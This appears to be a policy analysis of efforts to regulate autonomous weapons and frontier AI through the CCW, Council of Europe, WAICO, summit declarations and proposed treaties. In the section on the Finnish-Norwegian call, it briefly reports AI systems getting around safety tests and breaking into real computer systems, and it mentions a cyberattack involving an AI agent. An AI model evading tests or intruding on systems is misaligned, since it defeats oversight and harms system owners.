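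"Collapse" also suggests that a treaty was within reach, which is doubtful. A mandate to negotiate would not have removed anyone's veto. CCW members agreed on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions in 2007, but the talks ended four years later without a protocol. When the majority was defeated in November, it mostly lost a political commitment that it could have held Russia and the United States to.

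### Where the talks could go

Staying in the CCW requires no new decision. Supporters of a treaty could use the 2027 sessions to draft the strongest text they can and keep the military powers in the discussion. For binding rules, the group would have to recommend a protocol by consensus and the members would then have to adopt it by consensus, so each opponent has at least two more chances to block it.

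A General Assembly mandate would remove the veto if it let the conference make decisions by vote. The numbers look favourable, since the sponsors of October's resolution could lose 40 of their 163 votes and still match the 123 that started the talks on the nuclear weapons ban in 2016. Even if all 40 changed sides, the sponsors would keep a two-thirds majority. But some governments probably voted for the resolution because it kept the talks in the CCW, and it is hard to know how many would support moving them. If the disarmament committee approved a mandate at its usual time, in October 2027, talks could begin in early 2028.

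An outside conference could start sooner, since it needs only a host and enough willing guests. The number of guests is uncertain, because support shrinks as the request becomes more specific:

| What governments have done | Number |
|---|---|
| Voted in October 2026 to urge the CCW to negotiate | 163 |
| Signalled support for a treaty, in a count cited by Løvold | 130 |
| Supported or were open to negotiating, at the review conference | 98 |
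| Said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the group's text | over 70 |
| Joined the call of 22 October for a strict mandate | 50 |
| Supported the one-year deadline at the review conference | about 12 |

Stop Killer Robots (2026) gives the figure for August and says that 66 of those states belonged to the CCW. Norway started the cluster munitions process with 49 governments, so 50 would be enough for a first meeting. But the 50 had asked for talks inside the CCW, with the United States present, and some might not join talks that a host country held outside it.

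The larger gap is the lack of a host. In 1996 and 2006, a government had offered to host talks elsewhere by the time the CCW conference closed. The accounts of the 2026 conference by Løvold, Jurist and 日本時事新聞 mention no comparable offer. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, came closest in September, when she told a forum in New York that Austria would work with "all states willing to move from deliberation to negotiation", according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). She was urging the CCW to start negotiating at the time, so this was not an offer to hold talks elsewhere, although her wording does not rule one out.

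### The case for leaving

On the morning the conference ended, Løvold concluded that states serious about rules "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" even after the majority had given up its demand for a binding result, so further concessions on wording seem unlikely to produce a treaty in a forum where Russia has a veto, at least while its army is using drones in Ukraine.

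The CCW's recent record supports this. It has not restricted a type of weapon since it amended its protocol on mines in 1996. In the past two years its members have had trouble agreeing on who may watch their meetings.

Supporters of leaving also have more to start from than Canada did. The September report contains a description of the weapons and a list of controls that all 128 members have agreed to. An outside conference could use that text as its draft and add the two bans that the ICRC wants. The United States and Russia would find it awkward to reject the parts they had already accepted.

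### Would the treaty miss the countries that matter?

The obvious objection is that the main developers would stay away. The United States and Russia oppose a binding instrument, Israel voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. Japan argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that effective rules need all the relevant countries, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

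For a country in Japan's position, this is a strong reason not to join. It is a weaker reason to prefer the CCW, because a CCW protocol also binds only the states that accept it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has 111 parties, 17 fewer than the convention. Russia could help write a protocol on autonomous weapons, weaken it, and then decline to join. Staying in the CCW makes sense if taking part in the talks makes the major powers more likely to accept the result. After the events of November, that seems unlikely for Russia. It is more plausible for the United States, which at least proposed a text, or for China.

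A treaty made outside the UN also cannot count on the kind of stigma that seems to have restrained American use of landmines. The United States had little need for landmines, whereas autonomous weapons, as Blanchard explains, can keep working where a drone has lost contact with its operator, make up for a shortage of soldiers, and cost little to replace. Stigma will probably be slower to affect armies that value those advantages.

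### Security and definitions

Those advantages also raise the worry that a conference of the willing would neglect military needs. At the New York forum, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wanted rules that would assure states "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests". Nigeria supports a treaty, so supporters as well as opponents make this argument. Five countries near Russia have recently left the landmine ban, and they would presumably scrutinise any limit on a weapon that might help them hold a border.

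The severity of the problem depends on who attends and what the treaty bans. France, Germany and Italy supported the October call, and they could represent the interests of armies that expect to use these weapons. At the Dublin conference in 2008, allies of the United States won an article protecting joint operations, even though a majority could have outvoted them. The ICRC's plan is also narrower than the landmine ban. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. A country could still use autonomous drones against tanks, within limits.

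Definitions are a harder problem. A state can count and destroy its landmines, but a software change may let a remotely controlled drone choose its own targets, and inspectors looking at the wreckage might not be able to tell which way it had been operating. Few governments want to ban the guns that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A rule about weapons that target people would still allow those guns, but it would not solve the problem of checking compliance.

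Changing forums does not make the definition easier or harder to write. The CCW includes the states with the most technical knowledge, but some of them benefit from leaving the definition unsettled. The September wording is probably good enough to begin negotiations, but not to serve as the final definition.

### Ban or nothing

Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, raised a different objection before the review conference, arguing that a "ban or bust" debate had made it look as if states could only choose between a treaty and failure. In research with a colleague, Blanchard found that policymakers were considering many other options, including political declarations and guidance on existing law. Some regard these as steps towards a treaty, while others fear that a weak agreement now would rule out a stronger one later. States may therefore agree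 on more than they realise, though Blanchard allows that a franker discussion might instead reveal more disagreement.

The last night in Geneva partly tested Blanchard's point. The majority gave up the protocol, then the presumption of a protocol, and finally any mention of prohibitions, but Russia still refused to negotiate, so the majority's rigidity does not explain the result. The point may apply better to the United States, whose non-binding document might have shared much of its content with the majority's protocol. Work under the new mandate will show whether it does, because delegates can now write the rules before deciding whether to make them binding.

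That is a fair reason to let the Geneva group hold its first session in March 2027, but hesitant governments could also use it to justify waiting much longer. The seven sponsors accepted the mandate along with everyone else, so if they left at once, critics could accuse them of never having tried it. Norway faced the same accusation in 2006 and left anyway, but it had a plan as well as a list of sympathetic governments. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons seem to have such a list but no plan yet.

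Waiting until 2028 may leave governments with more to give up by signing a treaty, whichever forum writes it. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but that armies have not yet deployed them widely. By 2028, more armies may depend on them.

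## What has already been agreed on AI outside UN bodies?

Governments have made two treaties on AI outside UN bodies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, finished one in 2024. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the other in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Neither appears to limit how companies develop frontier AI. Governments have asked for such limits only in non-binding political statements, most recently in a call started by Finland and Norway in September 2026 and a declaration signed in Paris that November.

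### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, has also produced a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A committee negotiated it from 2022 to March 2024. The Council's 46 member states took part, as did the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, but China and Russia did not. The Council's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

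Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions. They must assess and manage the risks of these systems, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. They must also consider whether to ban or pause uses that they judge incompatible with human rights. The convention has no court or penalties. Each party supervises itself through its own national bodies and reports to the other parties within two years of joining.

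The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to add companies, and the European Union wanted it to cover both. Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may do so through "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. A government could therefore probably join without putting any new legal duty on the private companies that develop nearly all frontier AI.

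The convention doesn't cover national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too. That exemption matters for frontier AI because some of the risks arise while a developer is still training a model or using it only internally.

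The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union, the United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Nobody had ratified it by mid-2025, but the threshold is low enough that it could have been met since. The Council's treaty register lists the current status.

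The preamble to the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (*Σύμβαση-πλαίσιο του Συμβουλίου της Ευρώπης σχετικά με την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, Greek text). As with the Budapest Convention, a country that did not take part in the negotiations can join only by invitation.

### China's new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. No country had formally announced before then that it would join, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua's report of the ceremony, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026),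 mentions no conference at which governments negotiated the text, so it is unclear how much the other 28 signatories shaped it.

The agreement sets out the organisation's purposes, functions, structure, membership and method of making decisions. The fullest description of its work is a state television report carried in Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The organisation's priority will be to help developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, encourage open-source projects and support the UN's role in governing AI.

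The same report describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining will not place unnecessary restrictions on any country's AI development. It mentions no power to inspect companies or penalise members. WAICO therefore looks more like a development agency than a regulator, although the agreement's stated aims include making AI safe.

The first signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also names Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. None of the members these reports name belongs to the European Union or the G7.

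"Founding member" here means a country that has signed. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that preparations to set up the organisation were still under way, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

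UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI initiative Xi Jinping launched in 2023. He also said "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helped China present the organisation as friendly to the UN, but the agreement makes it an independent body.

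### Summits since 2023

Governments have also issued voluntary statements at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to AI Democratic Governance's *Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* (2026). In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union went further and agreed to work on red lines for severe risks. Their statement gave few specifics, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

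The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no red lines. Its statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, commended the role of the two earlier summits but only noted the voluntary commitments made there. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries backed a declaration in favour of "open," "inclusive," and "ethical" AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. New Delhi hosted the following summit in February 2026.

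The broad statements have attracted more countries than the specific ones, but support also depends on who is in office and who is hosting:

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Finnish-Norwegian call, 22 September 2026 | Paris, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| China | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Britain | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
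| France | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| India | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Canada | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Norway | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A separate series of summits deals with military AI. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states that endorsed the outcome of the 2026 meeting in Spain. The United States, China and Russia are not on the list.

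### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a one-page statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It was a response to recent cases of AI systems getting around safety tests and breaking into real computer systems. The signatories want:

- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation";
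- governments to coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to one another and give every region access to expertise;
- UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

The proposed institution could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is more concrete than anything in the earlier summit statements. A body that verifies compliance would need access to companies or their computers, and governments would probably need a treaty to grant that access. But the signatories ask governments only to explore the idea and do not mention a treaty.

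The first signatories included leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission also signed. By 22 September, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then, and the statement remained open to others.

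### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, some by video. The resulting declaration of 9 November refers to the September call as groundwork, although France had not signed that call. The declaration is longer and addresses most of its detailed demands to companies, several of which signed the declaration.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down the models they control, including models still in training or used only in-house. The declaration therefore covers the stage of development that the Council of Europe's convention mostly exempts,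 but it has no legal force.

The governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and agreed that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Governments and companies together committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing results that are not sensitive. They were more cautious about incidents and spoke of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The safety standards are left to "competent national authorities", so a company's obligations could differ considerably between countries.

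The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's version of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both versions list nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian version also lists Sakana AI.

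The two versions also differ slightly in wording. Both call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch one adds "verification", which is one of the hardest subjects for a treaty on frontier AI. At a diplomatic conference, delegates would have had to authenticate a single text before anyone signed it.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise on disclosure.

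### Could one of these statements start a treaty process?

Neither of the autumn statements could serve as an entry declaration yet. The Oslo Declaration of 2007, which began the cluster munitions process, shows how much is missing:

| | Oslo Declaration, 2007 | Finnish-Norwegian call, 2026 | Paris declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a binding treaty | yes | no | no |
| Deadline | end of 2008 | none | none |
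| Schedules further meetings | yes | no | no |
| States | 46 | 21 on 22 September | 9 on 10 November |
| Companies among the signatories | no | no | yes |

The September call is closer to Sweden's 2006 declaration on cluster munitions, which gave Norway a list of governments to invite. The first name on the September call is Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, who was its foreign minister in 2006.

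Støre knows how to run a conference outside the UN, and Canada and Ireland, which also signed the call, have hosted such conferences. But none of the three has offered to host a treaty negotiation on frontier AI, and the call directs its proposal for an institution to UN members. Most of the states that usually join them in such efforts are also missing from the call's first list. Ireland is the only one of the seven states that proposed a mandate on autonomous weapons in October 2026 to appear on it. Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, which helped lead the cluster munitions process, are absent.

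To turn the call into an entry declaration, its sponsors would have to replace "explore" with a promise to conclude a binding agreement by a set date, and some signatories would probably drop out. Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates may endorse human control of AI without wanting inspectors in their data centres. The sponsors could leave the institution's powers vague in the declaration, as Norway did with "unacceptable harm" in 2007, and settle them during the talks.

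The Paris declaration is less suitable because it mixes promises by states with promises by companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty between states. It could still supply content for such a treaty. Both autumn statements support sharing information on serious incidents. This may be the easiest subject for a first treaty, since governments would have to report problems to one another but would not have to stop any company's work.

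The two existing treaties are also possible starting points. Members of the Council of Europe could negotiate a protocol on frontier AI, just as they negotiated protocols to the Budapest Convention on other subjects, but they would have to get around the exemptions for research and security. WAICO will give its members a permanent place to negotiate, but China has advertised it as a body that will not restrict its members.

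### Are rival groupings forming?

Governments have to some extent split into separate groups on AI. China leads an organisation whose known members are mostly developing countries, while European governments and their partners have backed the September call and the Paris declaration. The United States has joined neither group. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (July 2026) describes the split between the two largest AI powers.

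Some countries have backed more than one of these initiatives. Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July, when its president praised China's leadership, and signed the Finnish-Norwegian call two months later. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and endorsed the military AI declaration issued in Spain.

These countries have not had to choose, because the texts do not conflict. WAICO offers training and technology, while the September call is mainly about testing and oversight. The call's signatories also promised not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI, which is close to WAICO's main purpose. Several countries have similarly signed both the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the UN one.

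The groups would become real rivals if each set its own safety standards and refused to recognise the other's tests. A company selling a model in both Kazakhstan and Germany might then face two sets of rules, and a country that had signed up to both would have to decide which to enforce. WAICO is not running yet, and the institution that Finland and Norway want does not exist, so such a conflict is some way off.

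Britain may try to bring the groups together. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, which decides by consensus.

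## Would an AI treaty matter without the United States and China?

Middle powers could use a treaty among themselves for some useful purposes, such as sharing reports of AI incidents, but they could not use it to limit how capable frontier AI becomes. Nearly all the companies that could exceed such a limit are American or Chinese, and neither government signed the Finnish-Norwegian call or the Paris declaration in autumn 2026.

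### Where frontier AI is

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind. Computing power is also concentrated in the two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a sample of large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else. The gap between the two may be wider among the largest data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

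Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that only a few AI companies and their home governments can apply "the brakes" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

Landmines differed from AI in important ways. They were cheap, dozens of countries made them, and most armies could manage without them. A country that gave them up also made its own fields safer, whatever its neighbours did. But people in Norway can use or misuse a model trained in Texas, so a Norwegian promise not to train dangerous models does little to protect Norwegians.

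A ban on landmines is also hard to verify, because mines are small and easy to hide. Weak checks were enough for the Mine Ban Treaty because a party that cheated gained little. A government that secretly trained a much more capable AI system might gain a great deal, so its rivals would want much stronger proof that it was complying. Large clusters of chips are easier to find than mines because they are expensive and use a lot of electricity, but an inspector also has to know what the chips are doing.

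### What Washington and Beijing say about binding rules

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi Jinping called on the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control.

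The American government has been more flexible when dealing with China alone. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of incidents (both official announcements are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

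These arrangements are still limited. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week after Bessent's speech, public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the United States kept its chip export controls out of the talks when it proposed the channel. The United States then tightened those controls just before the Shenzhen summit. The two presidents agreed at the summit on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to one outlet, BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). After their September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's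 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China sounds more open to global rules, but it wants them made at the UN. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for a governance framework built on "broad-based consensus", with the UN as the main channel (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). When a reporter later asked whether the new dialogue with the United States meant that China had changed its position, Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China would also talk to the United States (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

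None of these Chinese statements offers a binding limit on Chinese developers. When the heads of several American companies called for slower development in September, Guo responded by warning against "fear-mongering" (People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). China went outside the UN to found WAICO, but it was the host there, and it would probably decline an invitation to a conference outside the UN planned by European governments.

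### What company leaders would accept

Company leaders have been more willing than either government to ask for international rules. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without giving details, as Stokel-Walker reports.

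Amodei and Altman both briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments;
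- common standards for testing models, and a system for notifying other states of serious incidents.

Altman also wanted common standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which had suffered a cyberattack involving an AI agent in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

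A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would demand little of these companies, since none of them sells such assistance and a 1972 treaty already bans the weapons. Verification would demand much more, because outsiders would need access to their models or data centres. The companies' support may still help a treaty by removing a likely source of lobbying against it, but they cannot ratify one. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that they had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" for the UN's own talks on AI.

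### Could a norm restrain countries outside the treaty?

Supporters of a middle-power treaty can cite American restraint on landmines, but the United States had little use for them. The American and Chinese governments regard frontier AI as a source of economic and military strength, and nobody has yet shown that stigma can make a great power give up something it values that much.

The best evidence so far comes from military AI. In late October the United States voted against a UN resolution urging treaty talks on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. About three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Twelve years of talks in Geneva may have made that principle hard to reject,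 but generals also have their own reasons to want people in command. And "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching on a system that chooses its own targets.

Companies may also accept a norm that their governments do not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris declaration although the United States did not. This suggests that companies might accept norms on disclosure and testing, which many customers want anyway. It is weaker evidence that they would keep a promise to stop training larger models, because a company that did so could lose its business to one that did not.

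### Chip-making machines, markets and data-centre sites

Middle powers also have more concrete leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Japan supplies other equipment and chemicals that chip factories need.

Governments have already used this leverage on behalf of the United States. The Netherlands has withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019, under American pressure, and Japan restricted its own exports of chip-making equipment in 2023. These controls have slowed China's chip industry. Using the same leverage against the United States would be much harder, because ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, and American export law applies to foreign products that contain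 American technology. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence.

The countries concerned have not agreed on a purpose either. The Netherlands signed both autumn statements on frontier AI, Japan signed only the Paris declaration, and South Korea was not among the first signatories of either. Taiwan is not a UN member, and most governments would not accept it as a party to a treaty.

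Setting conditions for market access looks more promising. The European Union's AI Act bars systems that break its rules from the EU market and puts extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with those duties, but Meta refused. So a large market can change what American companies do without a treaty or their government's consent. A group of countries with common testing rules would be an even larger market. Washington might retaliate, though. Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

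A government that controls access to customers has power over the products a company wants to sell, but much less over a model that the company uses only in-house. A developer could keep its most dangerous system in California for its own research and sell Europeans a safer one.

Data-centre sites are the weakest of these forms of leverage. A host government can inspect a building on its own territory, and OpenAI has announced projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, both of which signed the September call. But a developer that dislikes the terms can train its models somewhere else. Sites abroad would matter more if power shortages made data centres hard to build in the United States. Even then, host countries would have to agree on the same terms, or developers would choose the least demanding country.

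### Could the great powers join after a crisis?

The remaining argument for starting without the United States and China is that they could join a finished treaty after a serious accident. The history of nuclear safety partly supports this. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before, so negotiators had something to start from. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined the convention by the end of 1988.

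Syria's case fits the argument more closely, because the treaty already existed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, less than a month after a sarin attack near Damascus. But it joined under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. No group of middle powers could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

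The early nuclear age suggests that a crisis may not be enough to produce an international agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of the studies finds that the shock of the atomic bomb made radical ideas respectable between 1944 and 1951, including the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The plan still failed, and another study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

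The incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of this question. They helped prompt both the Finnish-Norwegian call and the American-Chinese alert channel, which the two governments announced within days of each other. The United States and China made their own arrangement instead of signing the text that others had written. A more detailed treaty might be even harder for them to accept, since its drafters would have settled the definitions and voting rules without them.

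A crisis may also come too late for some kinds of treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Afterwards, they would have to control everyone who could run a copy of it as well as everyone who could train a new one. A notification treaty, by contrast, would still be useful after the first accident, as the Chernobyl convention was.

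### What published proposals would do about outsiders

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, drafted a full treaty to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. The institute expects extinction if anyone builds such AI with current methods. Scher and colleagues wrote that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, another developer might take the lead in perhaps two years. Their treaty therefore begins with the United States and China and then extends to everyone else.

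The draft limits training by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | only with monitoring and the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

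This ceiling is very low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the maximum, and the EU's extra duties begin only at ten times it. Owners would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 running at half its top speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could not easily get around the ban by using a cluster too small to be monitored.

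The two founding powers would control almost everything under the draft. At first, only they would sit on its Executive Council, each with a veto, and they could decide whether to admit others. Countries outside the treaty could not get AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, if these failed, use other means to disrupt the work. The treaty alone could not make it lawful to attack a non-party's data centres.

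Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. They have a more practical plan for Taiwan, which would declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, much as it already does for nuclear safeguards without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is less drastic. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose that national AI safety institutes examine every model above a certain size and that governments pause development if an institute finds the risk unacceptable. The institutes would set this threshold, which may be wise, because the thresholds in the proposals they reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten write that the treaty would have to include the United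 States and China to be effective.

Their review also shows how other authors would treat outsiders:

| Proposal | Who joins | Pressure or reward for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, then everyone | no AI chips, then sanctions, then disruption |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | United States and China first, then the EU | joint research and shared benefits are common suggestions for treaties of this kind |
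| Trager and colleagues | countries that meet common standards | limits on trade in AI products with countries that do not |
| Villalobos and Maas | as many countries as possible, under a broad framework treaty | market access and a share of AI's benefits |

Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a plan in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together keep essential inputs from countries that don't join.

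In most of these plans, the countries with the best AI put pressure on the countries without it. That would help an American-Chinese treaty spread, but a treaty of middle powers would need its members to pressure the countries with the best AI. Trager and colleagues' trade rule comes closest to allowing this, since the EU and its partners could in principle refuse products from an uncertified United States. They would then lose access to the strongest models, and few governments seem likely to choose that. Some of the studies Hatz reviewed also warn that clubs of advanced states deepen global inequality, an old complaint about nuclear treaties.

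### Who should join first?

| | Middle powers first | United States and China first | Everyone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | landmines, 1997 | test ban, 1963 | Baruch Plan, 1946 |
| Main advantage | willing governments can start without permission | covers most frontier developers | gives every country a say |
| Main weakness | leading developers' governments are absent | others must accept terms they did not write | a few governments can stall or dilute it |
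| Position in December 2026 | two political statements, no host for treaty talks | a dialogue and an alert channel | UN discussions, no treaty negotiation |

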